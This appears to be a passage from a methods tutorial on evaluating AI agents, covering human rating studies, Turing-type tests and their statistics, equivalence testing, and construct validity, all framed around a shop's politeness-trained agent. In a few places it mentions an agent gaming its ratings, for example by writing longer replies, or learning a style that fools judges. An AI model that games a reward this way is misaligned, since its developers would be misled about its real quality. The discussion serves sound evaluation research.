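A small study can't rank close competitors. A study with only four customers who write in a second language can't show that such customers react like everyone else. A nonsignificant difference also doesn't show that the agent is as polite as the shop's employees. That claim needs an equivalence test, which has its own sample-size calculation.

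A small study can estimate the variances needed to plan a larger one. Several raters must judge the same items in the small study, because otherwise the engineers can't separate differences in taste from ordinary noise.

### What to report

Readers can judge none of this if a paper leaves out the details. Of 20 basic items that Mei and colleagues looked for, the median paper reported seven, even though they gave credit for any information at all. Among the 68 human evaluations of style transfer, Ostheimer and colleagues judged 67 to be inadequately described. The details need not take much space, and Mei and colleagues fit most of theirs into one paragraph. A report on the shop's study should include at least:

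- **Quality:** the definition, the exact question, the scale with its labels, and the instructions.
- **Raters:** how many there were, how the shop recruited and paid them, their relevant background and training, and any connection to the developers.
- **Items:** how many there were, where they came from and who selected them.
- **Design:** the number of ratings per item and per rater, whether the same people rated every system, and what they knew about the source of the replies.
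- **Exclusions:** the rules for removing raters or ratings, when the engineers set them, and how many they removed.
- **Agreement:** the name and version of the statistic, its confidence interval, and each rater's average if the panel is small.
- **Result:** the size of the difference and its confidence interval, the test, and whether the analysis treats both raters and items as samples.
- **Sample size:** the reason for choosing it, and the smallest difference the study had a good chance of detecting.
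- **Data:** every individual rating, with anonymous codes for the rater and the item, so that others can check whether the result depends on one person.

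## Testing a claim that an agent cannot be told from a person

The shop might also want to claim that customers can't tell its agent from a human employee. Politeness ratings can't support this claim, because a polite reply can still be obviously automatic. The engineers need a *Turing-type test*, in which judges try to tell a machine's behavior from a person's. It is named after the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed an "imitation game" played through typed messages.

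### Two formats

In a *three-party* test, a judge questions a person and a machine at the same time, then says which is the person. The machine's *win rate* is the share of games in which the judge mistakes the machine for the person, and the judges' accuracy is the share in which they correctly pick the person. A judge who guesses will pick the machine half the time on average, so a win rate of 50% means the judges did no better than chance.

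In a *two-party* test, the judge questions only one witness, either a person or a machine, and says which it was. This is easier to organize, but the result depends on how readily judges say "human". Judges who took everyone for a person would give every machine a perfect score. A two-party test therefore needs human witnesses, so researchers can measure how often the same kind of judge says "human" about a real person.

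### Three pass marks

Researchers use at least three pass marks, and a machine can pass one and fail another with the same result.

The lowest threshold is a **30% confusion rate**, which a machine reaches if judges take it for a person at least 30% of the time. It comes from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was only a prediction. In Turing's own test, a man pretends to be a woman, then a machine takes his place, and the machine passes if judges go wrong as often as they did with the man. Judges who identify a machine 70% of the time can usually tell it from a person, so reaching the 30% threshold would not support the shop's claim.

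*AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues, 2024) used the 30% mark. Each of 102 Mexican students chatted for five minutes with three versions of a GPT-4o agent, prompted to be disagreeable, neutral or agreeable. The students judged them human 52%, 57% and 64% of the time, so all three passed. But the study had no human witnesses, so we don't know how often these students would have judged a real person to be human. Passing the 30% mark also doesn't show whether agreeableness helped, and the three rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.233).

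A stricter standard is **parity with human witnesses**, which requires judges to take the agent for human as often as they do real people. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a five-minute two-party test with 500 participants. Judges took real people for human 67% of the time, GPT-4 54%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22%. The gap between people and GPT-4 was statistically significant, so GPT-4 did not reach parity.

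GPT-4 did pass the third mark, **no significant difference from chance**, which Jones and Bergen had chosen in advance. Its 54% was not significantly different from 50%. In a two-party test, though, parity with real people is the better comparison. The judges took a third of the real people for machines, and they took GPT-4 for one noticeably more often.

### A game agent that passed

Milani and colleagues applied the chance mark to three video game agents that run to a target. The *symbolic* agent received a numerical description of its surroundings, and the *hybrid* agent received images as well. The new agent was a hybrid agent trained with the penalties for sudden camera turns, collisions and slow movement. It could also steer more finely because it had 14 possible actions, compared with 8 for the older agents.

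Each agent had its own study, with judges recruited on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. A judge watched two videos side by side, one of a person and one of the agent, and chose which of the two navigated "more like a human would in the real world". Every judge in a study saw the same six pairs. Software shuffled the order of the pairs and which side each video appeared on, and the judges never learned which videos showed a person.

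A judge's accuracy is the share of the six pairs in which that judge chose the person:

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | Middle half of judges | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| New | 92 | 0.50 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

The researchers calculated the intervals by *bootstrapping*. They drew a new sample of judges at random from the original judges, allowing repeats, took the sample's median, and did this 10,000 times. An agent passed if its interval included 0.5, and only the new agent did. Because the new agent's study had more judges, the researchers also repeated the calculation 100 times with random groups of 50 judges. The interval always included 0.5 and on average ran from 0.44 to 0.63.

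The fall from 0.83 to 0.50 is good evidence that the changes made the agent much harder to spot. Differences between the human videos in the two studies could explain some of the fall, but probably not most of it. The judges were about as certain of their choices with the new agent as with the symbolic one, although they were right far less often.

It is less clear whether judges are unable to tell the new agent from a person, partly because they could read the question in two ways. Milani and colleagues checked 53 of the judges' written reasons. Eleven were clearly about how people play video games, 2 about how people move in real life, and 40 could have been either. One judge objected that a real person would be badly hurt by a jump in one of the videos. A judge who thinks this way might recognize the human player and still choose the agent's video as more lifelike, which the study would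 count as a failure to tell them apart.

### Why a small study passes easily

The larger problem is that an agent passes if the confidence interval includes chance (50%). Smaller studies have wider intervals, so a developer could make a pass more likely by recruiting fewer judges. Suppose judges can pick out the person 60% of the time, and a study finds exactly that. With 50 independent judgments, the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the agent passes. With 400, it runs from 55% to 65%, and the same agent fails.

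In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), a study of group discussions generated by language models, 203 participants correctly identified the human conversations in 61% of 1,205 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval is 58% to 64%, well above chance. With only 50 judgments, the same 61% would have counted as a pass.

This is also why the check with 50 judges adds little to the case for the new game agent. It makes the comparison with the older agents fairer, but a smaller sample is unlikely to reveal a difference that the full sample missed.

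Using the median makes the test even easier to pass. A judge who sees six pairs can only score a multiple of 1/6. If all judges are equally skilled and all pairs equally hard, the population median stays at exactly 0.50 until the judges' true accuracy reaches about 0.58. The interval of 0.50 to 0.50 therefore mostly reflects this coarse scale rather than a precise estimate. With 92 judges, an agent would still pass roughly 80% of the time if true accuracy were 0.60. Under the same assumptions, a test on the share of correct answers among all 552 judgments would detect that difference from 0.50 more than 99% of the time. Milani and colleagues published their data, so other researchers can run that test.

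Six pairs is also a very small sample. If one run in ten contained an obvious giveaway, such as the agent circling a crate, there would be a 53% chance that six randomly chosen runs included none of them. The judges could replay the videos, but they couldn't block the agent's path to see how it reacted. Milani and colleagues suggest that such interference might lead to different findings, though a live test needs a judge and a human player to be available at the same time.

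Researchers still use this pass mark with small samples. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. They predicted that Finnish judges would spot the model, and preregistered that it would pass if accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. The model passed, with 17 of 36 final judgments correct, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. If undecided judgments count as half right, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 35% to 68%, so the study can't rule out that Finns identify the model two times in three.

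Wellyanto and colleagues got a similar result but interpreted it more cautiously. They built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that person's messages, and asked friends and colleagues to pick out the real one. The friends and colleagues chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds, which isn't significantly different from chance. The researchers note that 20 rounds can detect only large effects, and they don't treat the result as a pass.

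### Showing that a difference is small

*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that an *equivalence test* can distinguish a difference too small to matter from one that the study was too small to detect. Researchers choose a margin based on the smallest difference that would matter, and try to show that the true difference lies inside it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, describes the usual procedure, *two one-sided tests*, and recommends setting the margin in advance.

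Suppose the shop runs a three-party test in which customers chat with the agent and an employee, and the engineers choose a margin of 5 percentage points around 50%. They then run two statistical tests, one to rule out an accuracy of 55% or more and the other to rule out an accuracy of 45% or less. The shop can claim equivalence only if both succeed, which requires the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between 45% and 55%. A small study now fails because its interval is too wide.

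The number of independent judgments needed for 80% power is:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857

The 1.645 limits each test's error rate to 5%, and the 1.282 gives 80% power if true accuracy is exactly 50%. The 0.25 is the variance of a single guess between two options, and 0.05 is the 5-point margin. With 857 judgments, the agent would pass if customers picked out the employee between 410 and 447 times. A margin of 10 points would need only about 215 judgments, while a margin of 2.5 points would need more than 3,400.

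If each customer gives six answers, with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the requirement rises to about 1,072 judgments from 179 customers. The shop would also need many different conversations and several employees, because one unusually stiff employee could make any agent look human.

To choose a margin, it helps to assume that a customer either recognizes the agent or guesses. An accuracy of 55% then means that customers recognize the agent in 10% of games and guess correctly in half of the rest. The engineers have to decide whether 10% is low enough for their claim.

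The same method works for the shop's other claim, that its agent is about as polite as its employees. The plan with 300 customers, each rating replies to 10 messages, had a standard error of about 0.08 points. If the agent and the employees are equally polite, and employees' replies vary about as much as the agent's, this plan has an 80% chance of showing that the two are within about 0.23 points of each other on the 5-point scale.

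### Voice systems that failed

Clear failures are easier to interpret. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that respond to speech with speech, including 2025 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. In a recording studio, 28 people held conversations with the systems, most lasting 20 to 60 seconds. 397 players of an online game listened to these recordings and to conversations between people, and judged whether the second speaker in each was human. This amounts to a two-party test in which the judge can't ask questions.

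Over 2,968 judgments, players took the systems for human between 7% and 31% of the time. They took real people for human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. Every system was significantly below the researchers' pass mark of 50%, though the best would have passed the 30% mark.

The researchers prepared the recordings in ways that helped the machines pass as human. They told some systems to play a role, such as the speaker's mother, and not to mention that they were machines. They also evened out the pauses, discarded recordings in which a system revealed itself, and removed many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems couldn't imitate. The systems still failed, which makes the result more convincing, at least for systems of that generation.

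Raters scored the recordings on 18 features to find out what distinguished the machines from people. The systems came close to people in logic and in remembering what had been said. They did worse on rhythm, stress, emotion and small imperfections such as "um", and they agreed and apologized too readily. Players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those least familiar. A system could therefore pass a test that uses only listeners unfamiliar with AI, but fail with others.

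### The same model with and without a persona

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, gave typed conversation a harder test than their earlier one, because judges could compare a machine directly with a person. The judges were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 five-minute games. Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. Others were also told to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rates were:

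| System | Persona prompt | Undergraduates | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | no | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | none | 18% | 27% |

Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, since every AI system needs some instructions. That is reasonable, but the claim then applies only to the model with that prompt. If the shop tests its agent with a persona and later launches it without one, the test result doesn't apply to the launched agent.

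ELIZA was in the study to check that the judges were paying attention. If they had been guessing, it would have won about half its games. This check rules out careless judging, but it doesn't show that the study could detect small differences. By the rule for side-by-side choices, detecting a difference as large as ELIZA's takes about 36 judgments, while detecting one of 5 percentage points takes more than 1,000. The undergraduates easily spotted both models without a persona, but among the online workers neither model's win rate was significantly below 50%, so both would have passed if the study had used only that group.

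Five minutes might be too short to detect a good imitation, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute games and 205 new participants. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. The extra time did not help judges identify the language models. But LLaMa's result doesn't establish equivalence, since its 90% interval runs from about 49% to 62%.

### When judges choose the machine more often than the person

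GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% was significantly above chance, and Jones and Bergen treat this as stronger evidence than an ordinary pass. It is stronger statistically, because a small or careless study is unlikely to produce such a result. But it doesn't show that the model resembled a person more closely than a machine with a win rate of 50% would.

If a person and a machine behaved identically, judges asked to pick the human would choose each of them half the time. Judges chose GPT-4.5 in 73% of games, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their verdicts would identify the machine correctly in 73% of games. GPT-4.5 would therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points around 50%, because judges chose it too often.

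Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can match their idea of a person better than a real person does. Judges most often cited the witness's language style or the flow of the conversation as the reason for their verdicts. Some took ELIZA for a person because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. The persona prompt gave GPT-4.5 a style that judges associated with people. If a model were rewarded in training when judges took it for a person, it could learn such a style too.

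In the Finnish test, colloquial language often misled judges. In 23 of the rounds leading up to their final verdicts, they cited it as a sign that a reply came from a person. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. The model's prompt had told it to write casually, and many human participants wrote more formally. Judges did better when they relied on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, or on what they knew about the limits of language models. The overall result was close to chance partly because these better judgments offset the mistaken ones. So even when the win rate is near 50%, there can be differences that a better-informed judge could use.

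Jones and Bergen reply that people differ too, so if two real people competed, one of them might also win most games through personality or manner of expression. A win rate of 73% may therefore lie within the human range. They suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Researchers could test this by giving some of the human witnesses that persona. Even so, if a person won 73% of games, that would show judges could tell them apart from other people. Win rates will also change as people learn what machines can do, so any report of a pass should include the date of the test.

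Researchers can test whether an agent behaves more like people by comparing their behavior directly. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (Colbert and Saeedi, 2022) recorded the positions of players in a 3D maze, cut their paths into short stretches, and measured how far the stretches from two players differed. In one setting, two people had a similarity score of 70%. A trained agent scored 74% against the two people's combined paths, and a scripted agent scored 0%.

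The trained agent was not "more human" than the people. Two players with different habits can be far from each other while an agent in between is close to their mixture, and two people are too few to show how much players normally vary. The method agreed with human judges about the older agents in Milani and colleagues' study. Measured against recordings of people in that game, the symbolic agent scored 9% and the hybrid agent 20%, while random halves of the human recordings scored 91% against each other. But the method uses only positions, so an agent that swung its camera wildly while following a humanlike path would score well, although a judge watching the video would notice.

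## Checking that ratings track the intended quality

Even if the shop's customers agree with one another and the study includes enough of them, the average of 4.1 may reflect something other than politeness. Customers could be giving higher ratings to replies that are longer or that contain good news. To find out, the engineers have to compare the ratings with other evidence.

### Seven kinds of evidence

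Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of evidence for construct validity. Each suggests a check that the shop's ratings could fail:

| Kind of validity | Question | A check at the shop | A result that would count against the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | The customer-service manager reads the 20 highest-rated and 20 lowest-rated replies. | Several of the top 20 scold the customer. |
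| Content | Does the measure cover the whole quality and nothing else? | Customers explain their ratings of 30 replies, and the engineers compare the reasons with the definition. | Most reasons are about whether the reply solved the problem, which the definition leaves out. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same quality? | The engineers compare customers' ratings with the staff's scores on the four yes-or-no questions. | The two are barely correlated. |
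| Discriminant | Is it distinct from measures of other qualities? | Other customers rate the same replies for friendliness. | The two sets of ratings are almost interchangeable. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes that played no part in the measure? | The engineers look up which live replies led to complaints about rudeness. | Highly rated replies led to as many complaints as poorly rated ones. |
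| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the quality? | Customers rate refusals that give a reason, or the same refusals without one. | Giving a reason makes no difference. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the scores? | The shop uses the ratings to choose an agent for a month and looks at how different customers fare. | Second-language customers write back more often because they can't find the answer among the courtesies. |

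Face validity is the most subjective of the seven types, but Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a prerequisite, because implausible scores are unlikely to pass the other checks. Predictive and hypothesis validity are not clearly distinct, and some researchers merge them.

Convergent evidence can mislead if both measures have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a system that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It counts arrests instead of crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other system that counts arrests. Likewise, if the shop compared its ratings with a politeness classifier, a high correlation might only mean that customers and the classifier both give higher scores to text containing the word "please".

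A failed check doesn't always show what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) point out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct. If customers' ratings don't match the staff's scores, the customers may have rated carelessly, the four questions may be poor, or "politeness" may cover two things that the shop should measure separately.

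Cronbach and Meehl also relay an argument that a test is still a valid measure of intellectual ability if coaching improves both a pupil's score and schoolwork, but a poor one if coaching improves only the score. Training an agent on politeness ratings is a form of coaching, so the engineers should repeat the check on complaints after training.

Researchers seldom gather the full range of evidence. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed automatic measures of social concepts such as bias. Eleven had solid evidence of reliability, but only one had solid convergent evidence, and none had fully ruled out that its measure was measuring something else, such as topic or style.

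### Politeness or friendliness?

Suppose the engineers run the discriminant check, and the politeness and friendliness ratings of the 200 replies have a correlation of 0.60. That looks like two related but different qualities. But both sets of ratings contain noise, which lowers the correlation between them. If the politeness ratings have a reliability of 0.70 and the friendliness ratings 0.65, the engineers can correct for the noise:

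corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

= 0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.65) ≈ 0.89

If the errors in the two sets of ratings are unrelated, they increase the variation within each set but not the covariance between them, which lowers the correlation. So even if customers made no distinction between politeness and friendliness, the correlation would be only about 0.67. The observed 0.60 is close to that ceiling, so the raters hardly separate the two qualities. An agent that had only become friendlier would probably also score higher for politeness.

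The correction assumes that the errors in the two ratings are unrelated. If the same customer rates a reply for both qualities, a good mood may raise both ratings. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, the corrected figure would be about 0.75 instead of 0.89. The shop therefore asks different customers about friendliness.

The engineers also have to use the reliabilities of the scores they correlated. If they correlated averages over five customers, they need the reliability of a five-customer average, not of one customer's ratings. A reliability that is too low inflates the corrected correlation, sometimes to an impossible value above 1. Sampling error can also push it above 1. With 200 replies, the 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.50 to 0.68, so the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.75 to just over 1, even if the reliabilities are exactly right.

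In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) recommend estimating the corrected correlation with a statistical model of all the individual questions, which is more flexible than the formula. They also warn against applying a cut-off such as 0.85 mechanically. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population and still be different things. Conversely, a thermometer that works only above freezing and one that works only below it both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45.

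The shop's correlation of 0.89 might therefore mean that customers can't tell politeness from friendliness, or that the two nearly always occur together in these replies. Training may have raised both at once, so the engineers should also calculate the correlation separately for each agent. A more direct test is to add replies that show much more of one quality than the other. "We regret the delay and have refunded your payment in full" is polite but not very friendly, while "Ha, you forgot to plug it in again, didn't you?" is friendly but could easily offend. If customers give each of these replies about the same score for politeness as for friendliness, the engineers should write a clearer question or claim only that the agent has become more pleasant.

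### Counting humanlike behaviors in chatbots

Ibrahim and colleagues went further than most researchers in checking a measure against outside evidence. They wanted to know how often chatbots behave in ways that lead people to *anthropomorphize* them, or attribute human qualities to them. They chose 14 such behaviors from earlier research and had models count them in conversations. To see whether people recognize the behaviors consistently, they also asked 37 professional raters to label 924 chatbot messages, with three raters for each message:

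| Category | Behavior | Average agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personhood | Claiming to be sentient | 69% | 0.27 |
| Personhood | Claiming a personal history, such as a childhood | 87% | 0.62 |
| Personhood | Claiming to have family, friends or a partner | 92% | 0.49 |
| Personhood | Using "I", "we" and similar pronouns | counted by a program | – |
| Internal states | Expressing desires | 77% | 0.23 |
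| Internal states | Expressing emotions | 71% | 0.31 |
| Internal states | Claiming to set goals and act on them | 72% | 0.25 |
| Physical embodiment | Claiming to have a body | 85% | 0.42 |
| Physical embodiment | Claiming to move around | 84% | 0.55 |
| Physical embodiment | Claiming to see, hear or feel things | 79% | 0.35 |
| Relationship-building | Showing empathy | 56% | 0.11 |
| Relationship-building | Validating the user's feelings or opinions | 70% | 0.27 |
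| Relationship-building | Relating to the user's experiences | 61% | 0.20 |
| Relationship-building | Referring to a friendship or romance with the user | 96% | 0.10 |

A language model played the user in each conversation with a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", and adapted each to eight situations, two each for friendship, life coaching, career advice and everyday planning. This gave 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large). Three language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also one of the chatbots tested, read each of the 19,200 replies and voted on whether it contained each behavior except pronoun use.

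All four chatbots had similar profiles, with relationship-building the most common category, followed by first-person pronouns. Humanlike behaviors were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. Nine of the 14 behaviors first appeared in the second turn or later in at least half of the conversations that contained them, so a test of single replies would have missed many of these cases. Once a chatbot had shown one humanlike behavior, it was more likely to show another in its next reply.

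The human raters agreed most about whether a chatbot claimed a personal history, which is a clear-cut judgment, and agreed poorly about empathy. References to a friendship or romance are rare, which helps explain their low alpha, but rarity can't explain 56% agreement on a yes-or-no question. The finding that relationship-building dominates therefore relies partly on labels that people apply inconsistently.

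In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the behaviors matter to users by randomly assigning 1,101 adults to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. One version was prompted to show the behaviors freely, even agreeing to go for a run if the user suggested it, and the other was prompted to avoid them all. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. After a conversation of 10 to 20 minutes, they described the chatbot in their own words and rated it on four scales from 1 to 5.

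The average rating was 4.00 for the version with many humanlike behaviors and 3.25 for the other. The gap was widest on the scale from "machine-like" to "human-like" (3.99 and 3.01) and narrowest on the scale from "fake" to "natural" (4.20 and 3.71). A randomly chosen user of the more humanlike version would have given a higher average rating than a randomly chosen user of the other version about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. In an automatic analysis of the written descriptions, users of the more humanlike version also described the chatbot as if it were a person more often, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

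This is good predictive evidence for the behaviors as a set, because users' impressions played no part in the counts. It doesn't show which behaviors mattered, since the instructions changed all of them together. It also doesn't show that people would notice the much smaller differences between ordinary chatbots. People may have liked the second version less because it wasn't allowed to show empathy or validate anyone's feelings. That could explain part of the result, and the experiment didn't measure liking separately.

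### People tend to think a human made what they like

That explanation matters because liking and judgments of humanness are closely linked, at least for art. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analyzed a test that a popular blog ran in 2024. Readers judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and then named their favorite. The typical reader judged 60% of the pictures correctly.

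The 9,152 people who had judged their own favorite called it human-made 76.6% of the time. Others who judged the same pictures did so only 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues also allowed for how often each person answered "human" in general and how human each picture looked to everyone, and the difference was still 22.1 percentage points. It was positive for all 50 pictures and almost the same for AI-made favorites as for human-made ones:

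| | Judged human by those who chose it as their favorite | Judged human by others |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made pictures | 87% | 65% |
| AI-made pictures | 68% | 46% |

People were more likely to call a picture human-made if they liked it, but they were not clearly better at telling whether the pictures they liked were made by a human or by AI. AI-made pictures were slightly more common among the favorites than among the rest, so liking a picture was not evidence that a human had made it. Familiarity does not explain why people called their favorites human more often, because the difference was just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before. A taste for one style does not explain much of it either, because the difference was still about 20 points when Chen and colleagues compared each favorite only with pictures that the same people tended to call human.

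People named their favorite after judging all the pictures, so they might have chosen from those they already believed were human-made. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalyzed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before saying who wrote it. People were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written a poem for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point quality scale. The AI poems had a higher average rating than the human poems, 5.30 compared with 4.18, and people judged them human more often.

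Chen and colleagues discuss four possible reasons for the link. People may enjoy a work more because they believe a person made it. They may treat their enjoyment as evidence of a human maker. Some other impression, such as a sense that the work has a meaning, may raise both judgments, or people may want their answers to be consistent. An experiment in another part of the poetry study supports the first reason. People randomly told that the poems were by named poets rated them 0.81 points higher than people told that an AI had written them. Neither study changed how much people liked a work while keeping the work the same, so the second reason remains untested.

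The findings come from one blog's readers, a set of pictures chosen to be difficult, and ten poems. The link between appeal and perceived human-likeness may be weaker for customer service or video games, but the findings still give developers reason to suspect that any rating of human-likeness is partly a rating of appeal. If training makes an agent more pleasant, people may rate it as more humanlike even though its behavior is no closer to that of people. A realistic imitation of a dull or irritable person may score badly for the same reason.

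To check for this, the shop can ask a separate group of customers how much they like each reply, then compare the agent's replies only with employthe employees' replies that they liked equally well. It can also include replies from its most curt employee. If customers repeatedly mistake those for automatic messages, their judgments depend at least partly on whether they like a reply.

### Testing for length, fluency and topic

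Appeal is a *confound*, something that varies with the intended quality and could explain the ratings instead. Length, fluency and topic are common confounds in text. The number of emojis was one in the Bangla study, and a foreign accent can be one when listeners rate how natural a voice sounds.

Engineers can deal with a confound by **matching**. The shop's plan already matches for topic, because both agents answer the same customer messages. Suppose the trained agent's replies average 80 words and the old agent's average 40. The engineers can pick out the messages that both agents answered at about the same length. If the difference in politeness falls from 0.9 points to 0.2 on these messages, length, or something correlated with it, probably accounts for most of the original difference.

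Matching replies on length can also remove part of the quality being measured. Giving a customer a reason takes more words than giving an order, so the agent's replies may be longer partly because they are more polite. The matched messages may also be unusual, such as ones that need only a one-line answer. Matching can show that length could be a problem, but not that customers are rewarding length for its own sake.

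**Changing one cue at a time** gives clearer evidence. The engineers can take a reply and write several versions of it:

- **Original:** "We're sorry the lamp arrived broken. A new one is on its way."
- **Longer:** "We're sorry the lamp arrived broken. A new one is on its way. It is the same model in the same color, and it will come in the same kind of box."
- **Less fluent:** "We're sorry the lamp arrive broken. New one is on its way."
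- **Different topic:** "We're sorry the kettle arrived broken. A new one is on its way."
- **Blaming:** "You must have dropped the lamp. A new one is on its way."

They do this for perhaps 50 replies and show each customer only one version of each reply, so that nobody can guess the purpose by comparing versions. If the ratings measure politeness as the shop defines it, they should change little for the second, third and fourth versions and drop sharply for the last, which has as many words as the original. If the extra sentence raises the average by 0.4 points, length alone could explain a good part of the agent's improvement.

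It is hard to change only one thing. Customers may take the extra sentence as a sign of care, or the grammar mistakes as a sign of carelessness. The staff can answer the four yes-or-no questions about every version to see whether its politeness changed by accident. If customers say careless writing is disrespectful, the engineers have to decide whether their definition of politeness should cover it.

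Li and colleagues suggest having a language model write the altered versions. For each text, the model writes a neutral version that keeps the topic but removes the quality being tested, and researchers subtract the neutral version's score from the original's. This makes it practical to test thousands of texts, as long as people check that the model removed only that quality.

The third method is to add **known examples**. Li and colleagues recommend collecting some texts that clearly have the quality, some that clearly lack it, and some borderline ones before scoring begins. The shop's examples should separate politeness from its usual cues. If every polite example is long and every rude one short, customers could pass the test by judging length alone. The reply "please read the returns policy before you write again" is useful because it is rude despite its courteous wording.

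Perfect separation between two groups can be a bad sign. Cronbach and Meehl describe a questionnaire about attitudes to the church that was checked by comparing churchgoers with non-churchgoers. Finding no difference would have been a serious problem. But some churchgoers are lukewarm and some absentees are devout, so a questionnaire that sorted the two groups perfectly would be measuring attendance rather than attitude. If the shop compares its best-regarded employees with its worst, it should likewise expect some overlap in their politeness ratings.

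The engineers can also check many confounds at once by seeing how well a statistical model predicts the scores from those confounds alone. Li and colleagues did this with an automatic score for gratitude in short comments. Length and style explained only 2% of the variation in the score, while topic explained 78%. The topic figure doesn't necessarily mean the score is confounded, because the researchers measured topic from the words in each comment, and a word such as "thanks" is both a topic word and a sign of gratitude. When they added the gratitude score to a model that already used length, style and topic, the model ranked a comment that people had labeled as grateful above one that they hadn't 98.3% of the time, up from 96.6%. The known examples revealed an error that doesn't show up in these averages, a high score for a sarcastic "thank you" followed by an insult.

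### Why validation has no natural end

Each of these checks compares a rating with something else that could be wrong, such as the staff's scores or the number of complaints, because there is no true figure for a reply's politeness. Those would need validating too, and so would whatever the engineers used to validate them, so it seems that nobody can ever finish validating a measure of politeness.

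Cronbach and Meehl accept this conclusion but argue that it doesn't make validation pointless. In their view, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct.'" They use temperature as an example of progress without a final standard. People first judged heat by touch, and early thermometers seemed credible because they roughly agreed with it. Different observers then turned out to get the same readings, and samples of one material melted at almost the same point. Eventually, a theory of moving particles explained the readings. These findings made the thermometer more trustworthy than touch.

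A thermometer can correct judgments of temperature made by touch, but politeness ratings can be corrected this way only in part. If the shop's target is how polite customers find a reply, no instrument can show that customers as a whole are wrong. But a better question or a larger panel can still show that a particular set of ratings was wrong about what customers think.

Researchers build evidence that a test measures the intended quality by ruling out other explanations for its scores. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of proneness to anxiety. Students who score higher on it have sweatier palms when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might instead measure academic ambition. If the scores are unrelated to students' career aims but match their friends' ratings of how tense they are, ambition becomes a much less likely explanation. Similarly, the shop can list the main alternatives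 to politeness, such as length, friendliness and good news, and test whether each one explains the ratings.

The results can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the quality. In another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a creativity test correlate 0.40 with scores on a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the consistent variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that requires some creativity suggests that at least 0.60², or 36%, reflects creativity. So creativity probably accounts for between 36% and 84% of the consistent variation, and further studies can narrow the range.

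How much evidence the shop needs depends on how it will use the ratings. If it will train the next agent on them, it needs to know exactly how much customers reward length, because the agent could raise its score just by writing more. It doesn't need that precision to choose between two agents that write replies of similar length.

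## Replacing human raters with an automatic judge

The shop needs far more ratings to train the next agent on politeness than its customers can give. A modest training run might require scores for 500 replies at each of 1,000 steps, or 500,000 in all, while the planned study with 300 customers produces 3,000 ratings per agent. Each step's scores must also arrive before the next step can begin. Developers therefore often use an automatic judge during training, and many use one for the final evaluation too.

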